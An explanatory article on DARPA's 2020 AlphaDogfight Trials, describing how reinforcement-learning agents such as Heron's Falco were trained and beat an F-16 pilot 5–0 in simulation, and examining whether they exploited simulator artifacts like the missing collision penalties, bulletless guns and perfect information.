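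Heron used a simple reward based mainly on the angle between Falco's nose and the opponent and on the distance between the aircraft, plus some terms built on these. In its interviews, Heron hasn't given the formula, or scores for earlier versions of Falco like the ones available for PHANG-MAN. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Bell said in a live YouTube Q&A that the team planned to publish some details of its training later that year.

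Heron concentrated on aircraft handling before tactics. Darcey compared this with basketball, where a player may know exactly how to attack the basket but lack the body control to do it. Bell said the agents were still "not very good at flying at all" a week before the first trial, in November 2019.

### Smooth control and the hard deck

Falco sent about ten commands per second, while Bell thought most rivals sent about 50. In a live YouTube session reported by Aviation Today (2020), he said that the slower rate and smooth commands helped Falco aim. Because Falco had fewer chances to correct a mistake, when it lined up a shot it had to be on a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds.

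Smooth control matters because the cone is narrow. If the nose swings at 10 degrees per second, it moves one degree between consecutive commands from Falco, enough to lose an opponent in the centre of the cone. A policy with jerky commands would lose many hits this way, so training at a slow command rate may favour steadier flying. A faster policy can correct the same error sooner, but it can also keep overcorrecting.

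The published results can't confirm Heron's explanation. Lockheed Martin instead raised the command rate, replacing a control zone policy that issued 10 commands per second with one that issued 50, and its score barely changed. But the team made other changes at the same time, and its test did not measure aiming accuracy.

Falco's policy learned which commands tended to keep the opponent in the cone, without using an explicit model to predict either aircraft's motion. Bell told Aviation Week that building such a model is hard and that a bad one makes the agent worse. PHANG-MAN's policies also learned without one.

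Heron also had to stop its agents from flying too low. In earlier trials, they dropped below the hard deck in almost half the fights they began on the defensive. A diving turn can help a defender escape, but it loses altitude. Heron aimed to eliminate these losses for the final. Bell did not say whether Heron used a penalty and low-altitude starts, as Lockheed Martin did, or something else.

### How many years of experience did Falco have?

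Reports differ on how much experience Falco gained in training. According to *AI Versus Ace*, it flew 4 billion dogfights, equal to roughly 12 years of combat experience. That would make each dogfight last about a tenth of a second. Aviation Week also mentions billions of dogfights, but gives the agent's experience as 30 years.

Darcey told Overt Defense that the 4 billion were time steps, each of which he thought lasted 100 milliseconds. This matches Falco's control rate of about ten commands per second. At that length, the steps total 400 million seconds, or 12.7 years. That would be about 1.3 million fights if each had run to the 300-second limit, and about 13 million even if each had lasted only 30 seconds.

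In the same interview, however, Darcey said that the submitted agent had 31 years of flight time. At ten steps per second, that is about 9.8 billion steps, not 4 billion. It is unclear from either interview why the figures differ. The larger one may include experience from earlier versions of the network, or 4 billion may have been the count before training finished, since Heron described it as "at least" 4 billion. Falco probably had between 12 and 31 years of simulated flying.

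Either total far exceeds the flying time in a human career. The instructor Falco fought had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, while 12.7 years of continuous flight is about 111,000 hours. To simulate that much flight in five weeks, Heron's computers had to run at a combined rate of about 130 times real time, or about 320 times for the 31-year figure. Heron used its own servers, without renting a large cloud system.

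### Where Falco's head-on attacks came from

Darcey said that nobody at Heron told Falco to shoot head-on. In his account, the league's agents first learned conventional manoeuvres and became so good at defending that many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could score while the two aircraft were still flying towards each other. Those agents won more often, so Heron kept them.

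The reward during training and the choice of which agents to keep both influenced Falco's tactics. A reward for pointing at the opponent from a useful distance can be just as high in front of the opponent as behind it. Unless Heron's additional terms made a difference, the reward did not favour the traditional position behind the tail. The league then selected agents that won. Under the simulator's scoring, a head-on pass could win a fight in about two seconds, so the training setup favoured this attack without Heron having to program it.

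Lockheed Martin reached a similar attack more deliberately, by giving one policy larger rewards for close shots and encouraging it to take them from the side and head-on. The two teams used different algorithms and rewards but both ended up with head-on attackers, which suggests that the tactic suited the contest's rules and was not just a quirk of Heron's software. Darcey's account of the draws is plausible, but he presented it as what the team thought had happened and gave no figures for how often the league's agents drew before and after the head-on attack appeared.

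## What happened in the trials and in the 5–0 match?

At the first trial, many agents could not keep an aircraft in the air. Nine months later, at the final, two agents beat a trained fighter pilot without losing a fight.

### From crashing to dogfighting

The first trial ran from 19 to 21 November 2019 at the Johns Hopkins laboratory in Maryland, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). (A later release, DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), puts it in October, probably by mistake.) The agents flew a simulated F-15 against the laboratory's practice opponents. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020) calls this trial an exhibition. In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*, Javorsek said that many agents flew into the ground, while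 others "would just forget about the bad guy altogether" and fly away.

For the second trial, on 28–30 January 2020, DARPA switched the aircraft to the F-16, which suited the ACE programme better. The change also tested whether the teams' methods would work on another jet. The laboratory supplied tougher opponents, and the organisers ranked the teams for the first time. DeMay and colleagues write that the leading agents were already flying something like standard fighter manoeuvres four months after the programme began.

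So far the teams had fought only the laboratory's agents. DARPA had planned the final for April 2020 in Las Vegas, but the pandemic delayed it. The organisers added an online round-robin in May, in which the teams' agents fought each other, and another practice event in July. The final took place online on 18–20 August, and about 10,000 people from 93 countries registered to watch.

### Eight teams over three days

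The eight teams were Aurora Flight Sciences (part of Boeing), EpiSys Science, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people. Heron had about 30 employees (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*). There was no prize money, but the winner got Javorsek's old flight helmet.

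DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) describes the format. On the first day, each team fought five of the laboratory's agents. On the second, each pair of teams fought 20 times. Some of these fights began with one aircraft already behind the other, so an agent had to defend as well as attack. The first day counted for 20 percent of a team's score and the second for 80 percent. The top four teams advanced to a knockout on the third day. Each knockout match also had 20 fights, all from neutral starting positions, and the champion then faced the pilot.

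Heron's agent, Falco, led on the first two days. Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN placed sixth against the laboratory's agents but second against the other teams, and the weighting of the scores put it second overall. Perspecta's agent tried running away from the laboratory's best agent on the first day and from the other teams' agents on the second, with little success either time, and Overt Defense lists it last in the final standings. SoarTech, Georgia Tech and EpiSys Science finished fifth, sixth and seventh.

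### How Heron won the tournament

| Third-day match | Kills | Fights not accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 13–2 | 5 |
| Semi-final: Heron v Aurora | 17–2 | 1 |
| Final: Heron v Lockheed Martin | 16–4 | 0 |

The six fights missing from the semi-final scores may have been draws. Some may instead have ended at the hard deck, if the laboratory did not count those losses as kills. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times that day, but did not say which one.

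By the same outlet's count, Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against other agents across the event, which adds up to 229 fights. It fought other teams' agents only 180 times, with 20 fights against each of seven opponents and 40 in the two knockout matches. At least 49 fights must have been against someone else, most likely the laboratory's agents on the first day. Some of the 213 kills were therefore against agents much weaker than a rival team's.

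Falco's record was worse on the last day, when it lost 6 of its 39 decided fights in the knockout, or 15 percent. If the tally covers all three days, it had lost 10 of 190 before that, or about 5 percent. Its knockout opponents were stronger, and it started none of those fights with an advantage.

Trevithick called Heron's win over Lockheed Martin a major upset, although Heron had come into the day in first place. Heron won 16–4. If the two agents were equal and the fights independent, Heron would do that well less than 1 percent of the time. Most of the individual fights were much closer than the overall score. Pope and colleagues write that PHANG-MAN usually lost in the first head-on exchange but left Falco with little health.

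PHANG-MAN took 7 percent more shots in the final, but from farther away. Suppose its average shot came from 1,500 feet and Falco's from 1,000, and that all the shots lasted equally long. For every 100 shots by Falco, PHANG-MAN would have taken 107 and still done 20 percent less damage. (The distances are invented for the example, because the team did not publish the real averages.)

### The pilot and his cockpit

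DARPA withheld the pilot's name for security reasons, identifying him only by his call sign, Banger. He flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He had also recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, which trains experienced pilots to teach others. He was a strong choice of opponent, though unlike Falco he had not been selected through a tournament. He had watched Falco's earlier fights and knew that it would come straight at him.

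He flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. Besides the health bars, coloured flashes and direction icon described above, the headset showed a gunsight, the difference in height between the aircraft and the angle from which he saw his opponent. It also drew an enlarged stick figure of the other jet. DeMay and colleagues refined this display with help from current and former pilots.

He needed the stick figure because the headset's image of the opponent would show little of how it was rolling. An F-16's wings span about 33 feet, so from the front at 3,000 feet the jet takes up about 0.6 degrees of the pilot's view, slightly more than a full moon. The headset also had a low resolution, as Heron's developers acknowledged in The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. Falco received the roll angle as an exact number. The lack of physical strain also put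 Banger at a disadvantage, because it removed one of the cues pilots use to judge how hard the aircraft is turning.

### The first four fights

The five fights in the match all began from neutral starts, but at different altitudes. The commentator Justin Mock expected "a really close fight", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The first fight begins about four hours and 40 minutes into DARPA's recording of the day.

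Banger began with textbook manoeuvres and kept to the habits that go with the training rules. Falco flew more aggressively, attacking at the merge and destroying him quickly. Over the next three fights he tried to learn its methods and lasted a little longer each time, but he still lost. Sandboxx News describes Falco wearing down his health over a series of looping merges, so at least some of these fights took more than one pass.

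Dodging did not work either. Pressman (2020) reports in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won* that when Banger tried to duck out of the way as Falco flew at him, Falco twisted around behind him more easily than a human pilot could. At each merge, Banger therefore had to either point his nose at Falco and try to out-aim an agent that rarely missed, or turn away to spoil the shot and give up position.

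After the fourth loss, the pilot said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. He told the audience he would "change it up a little bit" for the last fight, Verdict reported.

### The fifth fight

Banger began the fifth fight by avoiding the head-on exchange. He opened some distance from Falco with hard turns and kept manoeuvring out of the plane of Falco's turn. Each time a target does this, the attacker has to roll and line up again, and must do so precisely because the gun only works within one degree of the nose. Banger survived the early merges for the first time.

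Banger then took the fight down towards the hard deck. Heron's earlier agents had often dropped below it when defending, and Bell told Aviation Week that Banger seemed to be trying to exploit that weakness. Fighting low also gives both sides fewer options to consider, because an aircraft just above the deck can't dive to regain speed.

The two aircraft ended up in what pilots call a two-circle or rate fight, each turning at about 9 g around its own circle. The winner is whoever brings the nose around faster. For a level turn, the turn rate in radians per second is:

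ω = g√(n² − 1)/v

Here n is the load in multiples of gravity, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 9 g and 500 miles per hour, an aircraft turns about 22.5 degrees per second and completes a circle in 16 seconds. If one of two identical jets averages one degree per second more than the other, by holding its speed and load closer to the ideal, it gains 16 degrees with every circle.

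A human has to keep checking the instruments to fly that precisely, while also watching the opponent. The Navy squadron commander who reviewed the match for The War Zone thought an agent would do it easily, and named Falco's efficient use of energy as one of its three main strengths. Falco stayed above the deck, eventually got its nose onto Banger and won. Although it is only one fight, it is the best evidence in the match that Falco could do more than shoot head-on.

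### Where the "15–0" comes from

The match score was 5–0. People sometimes quote it as 15–0, which appears to come from the Navy commander's article. He counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger. The count shows how one-sided the fighting was, but it is less certain than the match score. The simulated gun had no trigger, so whoever counts the attacks has to decide when one ends and the next begins.

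For the same reason, the report that Banger never fired a shot really means that he never got Falco into his weapon engagement zone.

Pressman also writes that Falco won all five rounds in under two minutes, which could mean per round or in total. Either way, the match had less than ten minutes of fighting.

### Lockheed Martin's 5–0

Like Falco, PHANG-MAN beat a human pilot 5–0, in a best-of-five match that the top teams could play against a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course. Press coverage of the final hardly mentions this result. Pope and colleagues do not name the pilot, but they refer to "the human USAF pilot" when describing all the matches against the top teams, so he may well have been Banger again.

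PHANG-MAN took head-on shots too, as well as shots from the side, and it exploited any mistake that cost the pilot a good position. This result is more informative than a second win by Falco would have been, because PHANG-MAN had lost 16 of 20 fights to Falco and tended to break off its attacks too early, yet the pilot still could not win a fight against it. The agents' advantage over him therefore did not depend on Falco's particular training or on how it kept aiming until the last moment.

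### What five fights against one pilot can show

Five fights is a small sample. An agent that won only 55 percent of its fights against Banger would sweep a five-fight match about once in 20 attempts. Based on the score alone, Falco might have been only slightly better than Banger.

The details of the fights make that very unlikely. Two nearly equal opponents would probably trade some damage, but Banger did none in five fights. The 15 attacks are not independent, because one good position can lead to several, but a count of 15 to 0 is still hard to explain by luck. Falco was clearly much better than Banger in this simulator, from these starting positions.

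Banger's record suggests that most F-16 pilots would have done no better at a first attempt, but some might have found a good counter sooner. DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that more pilots could try. The neutral starts led straight into a head-on merge, where Falco performed best, so the match did not test how Falco would have defended itself with a skilled human already behind it.

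Banger could adapt during the match, but the rules did not let the agents learn during the event, so Falco flew all five fights with the same policy. Banger did adapt, and his last fight was his best, but he had less than ten minutes of fighting in which to do it. He was also using a headset cockpit that the laboratory had built for these trials, against an agent with at least 12 years of simulated flying in the same simulator. A fairer test would have let several pilots practise until their results stopped improving before counting any fights. Since Banger was still improving when the match ended, it is unclear how close he would have come.

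We also can't tell from the match which of Falco's advantages mattered most. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Falco with adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but it issued only about ten commands a second. That is faster than a person can react to something new, but not enormously faster. Its exact knowledge of the opponent's position and motion may have helped more, as may its steadier aim. Separating these advantages would have required more matches, for example with a delay or some error added to what Falco observed. Banger said afterwards that technology can think and react faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment".

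DARPA was careful about the result at first. Javorsek spoke of "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" on the day, and Mock told Breaking Defense (2020) that the trials were not definitive, though they had produced an AI that worked in one specific scenario. Seven months later, the slides for Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. That may be true, but the trials are weak evidence for it, because no pilot in them had AI assistance and no aircraft had a missile or had to find its opponent with a real sensor.

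## Did the winning agent exploit the simulator or find a tactic that works?

Dan Javorsek, who ran the trials for DARPA, said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," according to The Next Web. He thought Falco might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator that nobody had considered, and he had noticed "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. Eric Squires, an engineer on Georgia Tech's sixth-placed team, used "exploit" as praise in GTRI (2020), his institute's review of the trials. He said the trials had shown that AI can "exploit an environment" and behave much as pilots do in real life, although a gap to live flight remained.

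Javorsek did not say what the artifact might be. Others complained more specifically that Falco broke safety rules, risked collisions without penalty, used a gun without bullets, knew exactly where its opponent was, and felt no physical strain. Each complaint needs a separate answer, because a head-on attack might still work with real bullets but be ruined by the risk of collision. In each case, Falco was exploiting the simulator if modelling the missing feature would have made the attack much less effective. Otherwise, that omission doesn't explain Falco's success, however unfair the match was.

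### The "AI theater" dispute

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, objected more broadly. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, she called the event "totally AI theater" and suspected that DARPA had picked dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. On the day of the match she had tweeted that dogfighting is "extremely rules based", that whoever can fly longest at the edge of the aircraft's limits wins, and that humans therefore "had no chance". Her explanation fits the fifth fight, a long turning contest at about 9 g, better than the other four. DeMay and colleagues attribute the 5–0 score to accurate shooting and quick kills at the merge.

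Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, called the "theater" label an "oversimplification". He expected that another example of a machine outperforming a human would spur useful research. He and Cummings disagreed less than the quotations suggest. McCulloh accepted that the match did not show algorithms were ready to take over the cockpit, and Cummings thought this kind of development work was critical but wanted much harder tests. Her standard was an aircraft that could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants, which a duel between two known opponents doesn't test.

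They disagree about how much the event was worth to the military. Either could be right whether or not the head-on attack works, since a publicity event can still produce a sound tactic.

### Did Falco win by breaking the rules?

Javorsek acknowledged to Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke the training limits on separation and gunshot angle. But these are peacetime safety rules that would not apply in a war, so leaving them out of the simulator was not an error. Enforcing them would have prevented the head-on attack without showing whether it works.

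Banger told Aviation Week that the rules had built habits into him, so he might not be comfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, or taking a head-on shot, "and the AI would exploit that". In this case Falco was exploiting a weakness in its opponent. The weakness is real, because pilots would take the same habits to war, but it may be temporary. GTRI notes that pilots don't typically train in virtual reality, and they could rehearse head-on shots safely in a simulator.

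Practice fights also distort combat. Commander Colin Price, the Navy squadron commander who reviewed the match for The War Zone, writes that crews often keep fighting after both sides have taken shots, until there is an obvious winner. They arrive at the debrief proud of their gun footage, then learn that the other aircraft had shot them well before. In combat, that earlier shot might have taken off a wing. Price wants instructors to keep stressing that the goal at the merge is to shoot first, and Falco did that. The simulator ended the fight at the first kill, so in this respect it was closer to war than a training flight is.

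Banger said that if he had an autonomous aircraft with him in combat against a single enemy, he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, goes further and treats the shot as a real strength of machines. He points out that game designers often slow an AI agent down to make a contest fair, but "War isn't fair", and armed forces would probably be glad of the extra speed and precision. This is a good answer to the complaint that Falco cheated, but it assumes that the shot would hit and that the attacker would usually survive taking it. The simulator gives much weaker support for both assumptions.

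### What a collision would have cost

The simulator left out debris and apparently collisions. Unlike the training rules, these dangers exist in every real fight, so an agent whose tactic depends on their absence may be exploiting the simulator.

Suppose an agent with perfect aim attacks head-on at a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, then turns away at 9 g while its opponent keeps flying straight. The more room the agent leaves between the two aircraft, the earlier it has to stop shooting.

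| Distance between the aircraft as they pass (feet) | Range at which the agent must turn away (feet) | Damage done before turning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 730 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1,040 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 1,470 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 1,800 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 2,320 | 0.07 |

An undamaged opponent has a health of 1.0. The figures overstate the agent's performance, because a real jet needs a moment to roll and build up to 9 g.

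Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. An agent that always stayed at least 100 feet away would do less than two-thirds of the damage of a full pass and would usually need a second pass to destroy its opponent, but its attack would still be strong. An agent that always stayed at least 500 feet away would have almost no attack. A collision penalty would therefore weaken the tactic more if the safe margin is larger.

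The opponent's behaviour makes it hard to say whether the tactic works. If the opponent turns the same way as the agent at the same moment, the gap between the aircraft doesn't open, and an agent can't be sure which way a frightened pilot will turn. Price thought that an AI would avoid the other aircraft without having to devote any attention to it. That may be true of an agent trained to avoid collisions. Falco did turn away, but probably because it could not score inside 500 feet and needed a good position for the next pass.

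An agent that destroys its opponent at 800 feet may also hit the debris, because it reaches the wreckage 0.64 seconds later. A 9 g turn moves it only about 59 feet off its path in that time, perhaps not enough to clear an exploding aircraft.

A head-on pass is also a game of chicken, since whoever turns first gives up the most damaging part of the attack. A pilot has to weigh that loss against the risk of dying in a collision, but an agent that isn't penalized for collisions has no reason to turn first. Banger was in no danger in the simulator, but he had learned to fly under rules that required him to turn away. Some of Falco's advantage may therefore have come from the lack of a collision penalty, even in passes where the aircraft never came close to colliding.

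### What should an expendable aircraft count as a loss?

A collision can kill the pilot of a crewed jet, while an uncrewed jet might be built to be expendable. Peter Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could draw enemy fire away from human pilots, much as a king might once have used a peasant on a lion hunt. Days after the final, Heron told Janes that it wanted a larger role in Skyborg, an Air Force project to develop drones that are "attritable", or cheap enough to lose. By May 2024 the Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028, according to Fortune (2024).

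If the aircraft is expendable, Falco's risks may look reasonable. But a low price on the aircraft changes more than its willingness to accept a near miss. Count the enemy aircraft as worth 1 and the agent's own as worth k. Suppose that each pass without a collision destroys exactly one of the two, and that the agent wins with probability q. The average value of shooting it out is:

q − (1 − q)k

A collision destroys both aircraft, so its value is 1 − k. Comparing the two, ramming is worth more than shooting whenever:

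q < 1/(1 + k)

If the aircraft are worth the same, an agent that wins more than half its passes does better by shooting. If the agent's aircraft is worth a quarter of the enemy's, ramming is better unless the agent wins more than 80 percent of its passes. At a tenth, the threshold is 91 percent. These thresholds overstate the appeal of ramming, because an opponent would try to avoid it. But an agent would still learn to ram if its own aircraft were valued low enough, and this would not be a simulator exploit, because ramming works in reality.

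A commander might not want this tactic, because a drone that rams one enemy can't fight the next. The same policy would also be lethal in a practice fight against a crewed jet. The penalty for losing the aircraft should therefore account for the missions it could still have flown, and should rise steeply when friendly people are nearby.

Falco's training fits neither the crewed nor the expendable case. If the simulator ignored collisions, as it apparently did, then a collision neither penalized Falco nor harmed the enemy, so Falco had no reason to avoid or seek one. Expendability might justify the risks Falco took, but only by luck, since it wasn't trained to weigh them against a benefit.

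### Would the attack work with real bullets?

Price considered the head-on shot a low-probability one for a human, and was impressed that Falco refined its aim and took the shot several times in the match. Scharre quotes a fighter pilot who called such shots "almost impossible" for people. But Falco never had to aim ahead of its target, which a real gun would have required.

Automatic systems were aiming real guns in flight decades before Falco. Australian Aviation's *Technology Explained* (1982) describes US Air Force flight tests of a system that linked an F-15's gunsight to its flight controls, so that the aircraft steered itself onto the target. In one automatic attack, the aircraft fired 110 live 20 mm rounds in 1.1 seconds at a towed target turning at 2.7 g, and 18 hit. According to the magazine, that many hits would be enough to put any fighter out of action.

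The target was 945 metres (about 3,100 feet) away. The AlphaDogfight gun did no damage at that distance, so the simulator didn't make shooting easier in every respect. But the F-15 attacked from 30 degrees off the target's tail, and a towed target doesn't dodge. The test is good evidence that a machine can hit a turning aircraft from behind, but only weak evidence about head-on shots.

Whether the opponent dodges matters because shells take time to arrive. They leave an F-16's gun at roughly 3,400 feet per second, and in a head-on pass the target is flying towards them at another 1,250. Ignoring drag, a shell fired from 3,000 feet arrives in about 0.65 seconds. By then, an opponent that started a 9 g turn as the gun fired will be 60 feet from where it would have been, which is more than the length of an F-16. At 1,000 feet, the shell arrives in about 0.2 seconds, and the same turn moves the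 opponent only 7 feet.

Real bullets would therefore make a head-on attack less reliable at long range and leave most of its value at close range, where the danger of collision is greatest, so the simulator's two omissions reinforce each other. If the agent can hit a dodging target only within 1,500 feet and turns away at 1,040 feet to leave a 100-foot margin, it has 0.37 seconds to shoot, enough for about 37 rounds. At the hit rate of the 1982 test, six would hit. Six explosive shells could well cripple a fighter, but the hit rate comes from a very different attack, and halving it would make the result doubtful. On these numbers the tactic might still work, though with much less to spare than in the simulator.

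A limit on ammunition would probably not have stopped Falco. An F-16 carries about 510 rounds, enough for five seconds of firing. Falco averaged three gun attacks per fight by Price's count, so it would have run out only if those attacks averaged more than 1.7 seconds.

Pilots were interested in guns that work from any angle long before learned agents existed. Major Loskill, an F-15 weapons officer who flight-tested gun attacks against fighters, spent two years researching the F-15's need for an "all-aspect" gun fire-control system and measured many of the limits of its gunsight. His work gives Scharre's view some support. If the head-on shot is so difficult partly because of the pilot's aim and equipment, a machine that aims better could make it practical.

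### How much depended on perfect information?

Nobody in the dispute denies that perfect information helped Falco. In *The Future of Air Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, Christopher Bassler argues that with perfect data a kill came down to reaction time at close quarters, which gave the AI a large inherent advantage. Aviation Today reported that Justin Mock, DARPA's commentator, called Falco's targeting "superhuman" but cautioned that no pilot has perfect information in actual combat. According to The Decoder, Heron's developers said it was not yet known whether an AI pilot could beat a human in real-world conditions.

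It is harder to say how much the head-on attack in particular depended on exact, immediate information about the opponent. Suppose Falco had received the opponent's position and velocity 0.3 seconds late and assumed it was still flying straight. A 9 g turn during the delay would put the opponent up to 13 feet from where Falco expected it. At 1,000 feet the simulated cone had a radius of about 17 feet, so Falco could still have scored. At 500 feet the radius was less than 9 feet, and Falco would have missed. Delay therefore does the most harm at the end of the pass, where the simulator gave the most damage. An error in the measured angle is worse, because a sensor off by more than one degree would spoil the shot at any range.

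However, an opponent in a head-on pass is directly in front, where a fighter's radar points. In a turning fight, the opponent is often above or behind the aircraft, out of the radar's view, but Falco had exact data on its position and roll. Perfect information may therefore have helped Falco more with its turning than with its opening attack, apart from the fine aiming at the end of that attack.

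Price was confident that an AI could take a valid missile shot faster than he could, even if it had only the data his cockpit already gives him. This is an experienced pilot's judgement that the trials didn't test. He also wrote that giving an AI the data it would need to fly as well in a real fight was "not a small undertaking". Pope and colleagues list imperfect and partial information among the first things to add to the simulator before putting their agent in an aircraft. Learned agents have since flown mock dogfights in a real jet, but the Air Force has not said who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

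### Freedom from physical strain

Falco's freedom from the limits of the human body made no difference in the match, because Banger felt no strain in the simulator either. Price lists it as one of Falco's three main advantages, and it would be one in a real cockpit. The first four fights also involved less sustained hard turning than the fifth, so the lack of physical strain can't explain their results.

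Nothing in the simulator discouraged the agent from making a sudden 9 g turn at the end of a head-on pass. If the same agent flew a real jet, such a turn could injure a pilot who wasn't braced for it.

Some enthusiasts expect uncrewed fighters to win by turning much harder than a human can bear. Bassler is unimpressed, because a missile fired by a human pilot can already pull far more g than any fighter. Falco's record is not evidence either way, since its simulated F-16 had the same structural limits as Banger's.

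### Did agents win by luring opponents into the ground?

The rules allowed another possible exploit, since an agent could win without aiming if it got its opponent to drop below the hard deck. Pope and colleagues report these wins separately from gun wins for Lockheed Martin's agents, so we can check how often those agents won this way.

In these tests, luring opponents below the hard deck was clearly not one of PHANG-MAN's main ways of winning. Over 3,900 fights flown by 13 versions of the agent, opponents lost by dropping below the hard deck 86 times, which is about 4 percent of PHANG-MAN's 2,189 wins. It happened between 0 and 6 times in each set of 100 fights. The version that Lockheed Martin submitted got 8 of its 191 wins this way.

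However, the opponents were Lockheed Martin's own agents, and the team had trained all three with a penalty for flying too low. Less careful opponents, such as Heron's earlier agents, were easier to beat this way. Pope and colleagues watched for the same weakness in their own agents. If an opponent forced many deck losses, they took it as a sign that the agents needed better low-altitude tactics. Heron has not published comparable counts for Falco.

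Even a win of this kind would only partly exploit the simulator, because pilots in real fights do fly into the ground under pressure. The 1,000-foot margin is the artificial part, since a real aircraft at 990 feet can still fly and shoot.

### Which claims hold up

| Claim | What is established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Falco broke the training rules | True of both aircraft, and not a simulator error | How well pilots would do if they practised head-on shots |
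| It paid nothing for near misses or debris | The simulator left out debris, and its published rules include no collision penalty | How much of the attack would survive a realistic cost; some loss is very likely |
| Its gun fired no bullets | True; machine aiming has worked with live rounds from behind | Whether it works head-on against a dodging target, which is plausible |
| It had perfect information | True, and a real advantage over Banger | How much the head-on attack depended on it |
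| It felt no physical strain | True, but it gave Falco no advantage in this match | Whether a person on board could tolerate the same flying |
| Agents won by luring opponents below the hard deck | Rare in Lockheed Martin's tests | How often Falco won this way |
| Falco used an unknown digital artifact | Javorsek raised it as a possibility | Whether there was one |

Falco most likely found a real tactic that looked better in the simulator than it is. Precise aim would help in any gunfight, and the first accurate shot matters even more in combat than in training. But the simulator gave the most damage at the end of the pass, where a real attacker would have to start worrying about collision and debris.

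A direct test would add shells, collisions and imperfect sensors to the simulator together and count how often agents still attack head-on. Neither the Johns Hopkins nor the Lockheed Martin papers on the trials report such a test. Researchers would have to train new agents under the corrected rules rather than rerun the old Falco, because, as Scharre points out, agents trained in games often cope badly with even small rule changes. He notes that OpenAI had to rework its agents for the video game Dota 2 whenever the developer updated the game. PHANG-MAN had similar trouble after training with ten times the normal health.

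## How were learned agents moved from simulation to the X-62A?

Long before anyone tried to put a learned agent in a jet, Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had problems when moved between two computers. Pope and colleagues found numerical mismatches of about one part in a million between graphics processors. These turned some wins into losses until the team used fewer decimal places.

Keeping only two decimal places works because two commands that differ by a millionth almost always become identical. They stay different only if a cut-off falls between them, which happens about once in 10,000 times. With four controls and 50 decisions a second, that leaves about one mismatch every 50 seconds, whereas nearly every command had previously differed slightly between the two processors. Each remaining mismatch is larger, but many short fights would run identically on both.

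Engineers can make two processors' outputs match this way, but they can't make a simulator reproduce the behavior of the air, engine and sensors to two decimal places. They have to make the simulator more like the aircraft or train the agent to handle the differences, and the teams that flew the X-62A did some of both.

### What changes in a real jet

A simulator's equations only approximate how an aircraft moves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a small example from X-62A flights in September 2024. They were testing an add-on that limits what a human pilot can ask the jet to do. Their simplified flight model treats the response to a g-force request as a lag:

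dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

Here N is the actual load in multiples of gravity, u is the requested load and τ sets how slowly the aircraft responds. N approaches u but never passes it, so capping requests at 4 g should keep the aircraft within 4 g. The real jet exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attributed to the delay between command and response. The overshoot did no harm, but an agent that had learned in simulation to fly exactly at a limit would sometimes exceed it in the air.

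Delay also makes aiming less accurate. If the nose is swinging at 20 degrees per second and the agent's information is a tenth of a second old, the nose has moved two degrees since that information was measured. The gun cone in the AlphaDogfight simulator extended only one degree to either side. An agent trained without the delay would keep correcting for where the nose used to be.

The X-62A flights largely avoided the problem of finding the opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the agent receives the opponent's state as data instead of working it out from radar or cameras. A real enemy would not send its position. Search, an Air Force test pilot, puts this data at fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits per second, including false warnings and lost targets. Even shared data can be wrong,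 and the same error matters more at close range. A 10-foot error in the opponent's position shifts the aim by 0.2 degrees at 3,000 feet but by more than a degree at 500 feet.

Running the network is the easy part of moving an agent to an aircraft. PHANG-MAN's three flying policies each had a single hidden layer of 12,288 units. A network of that size with 100 inputs, making 50 decisions a second, needs about 64 million multiplications per second, a light load for a modern processor. The onboard computer must still produce each output on time, and the output must match what the engineers saw on the ground.

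### The plan to start with small drones

In 2020, DARPA planned to test the ACE algorithms first in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft and finally on full-size aircraft in 2023. Dan Javorsek, then the programme's manager, considered the step out of simulation a critical test. He said in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* that earlier efforts had been brittle because some solutions were "over-reliant on digital artifacts from the simulation environment". He had raised the same worry about Falco.

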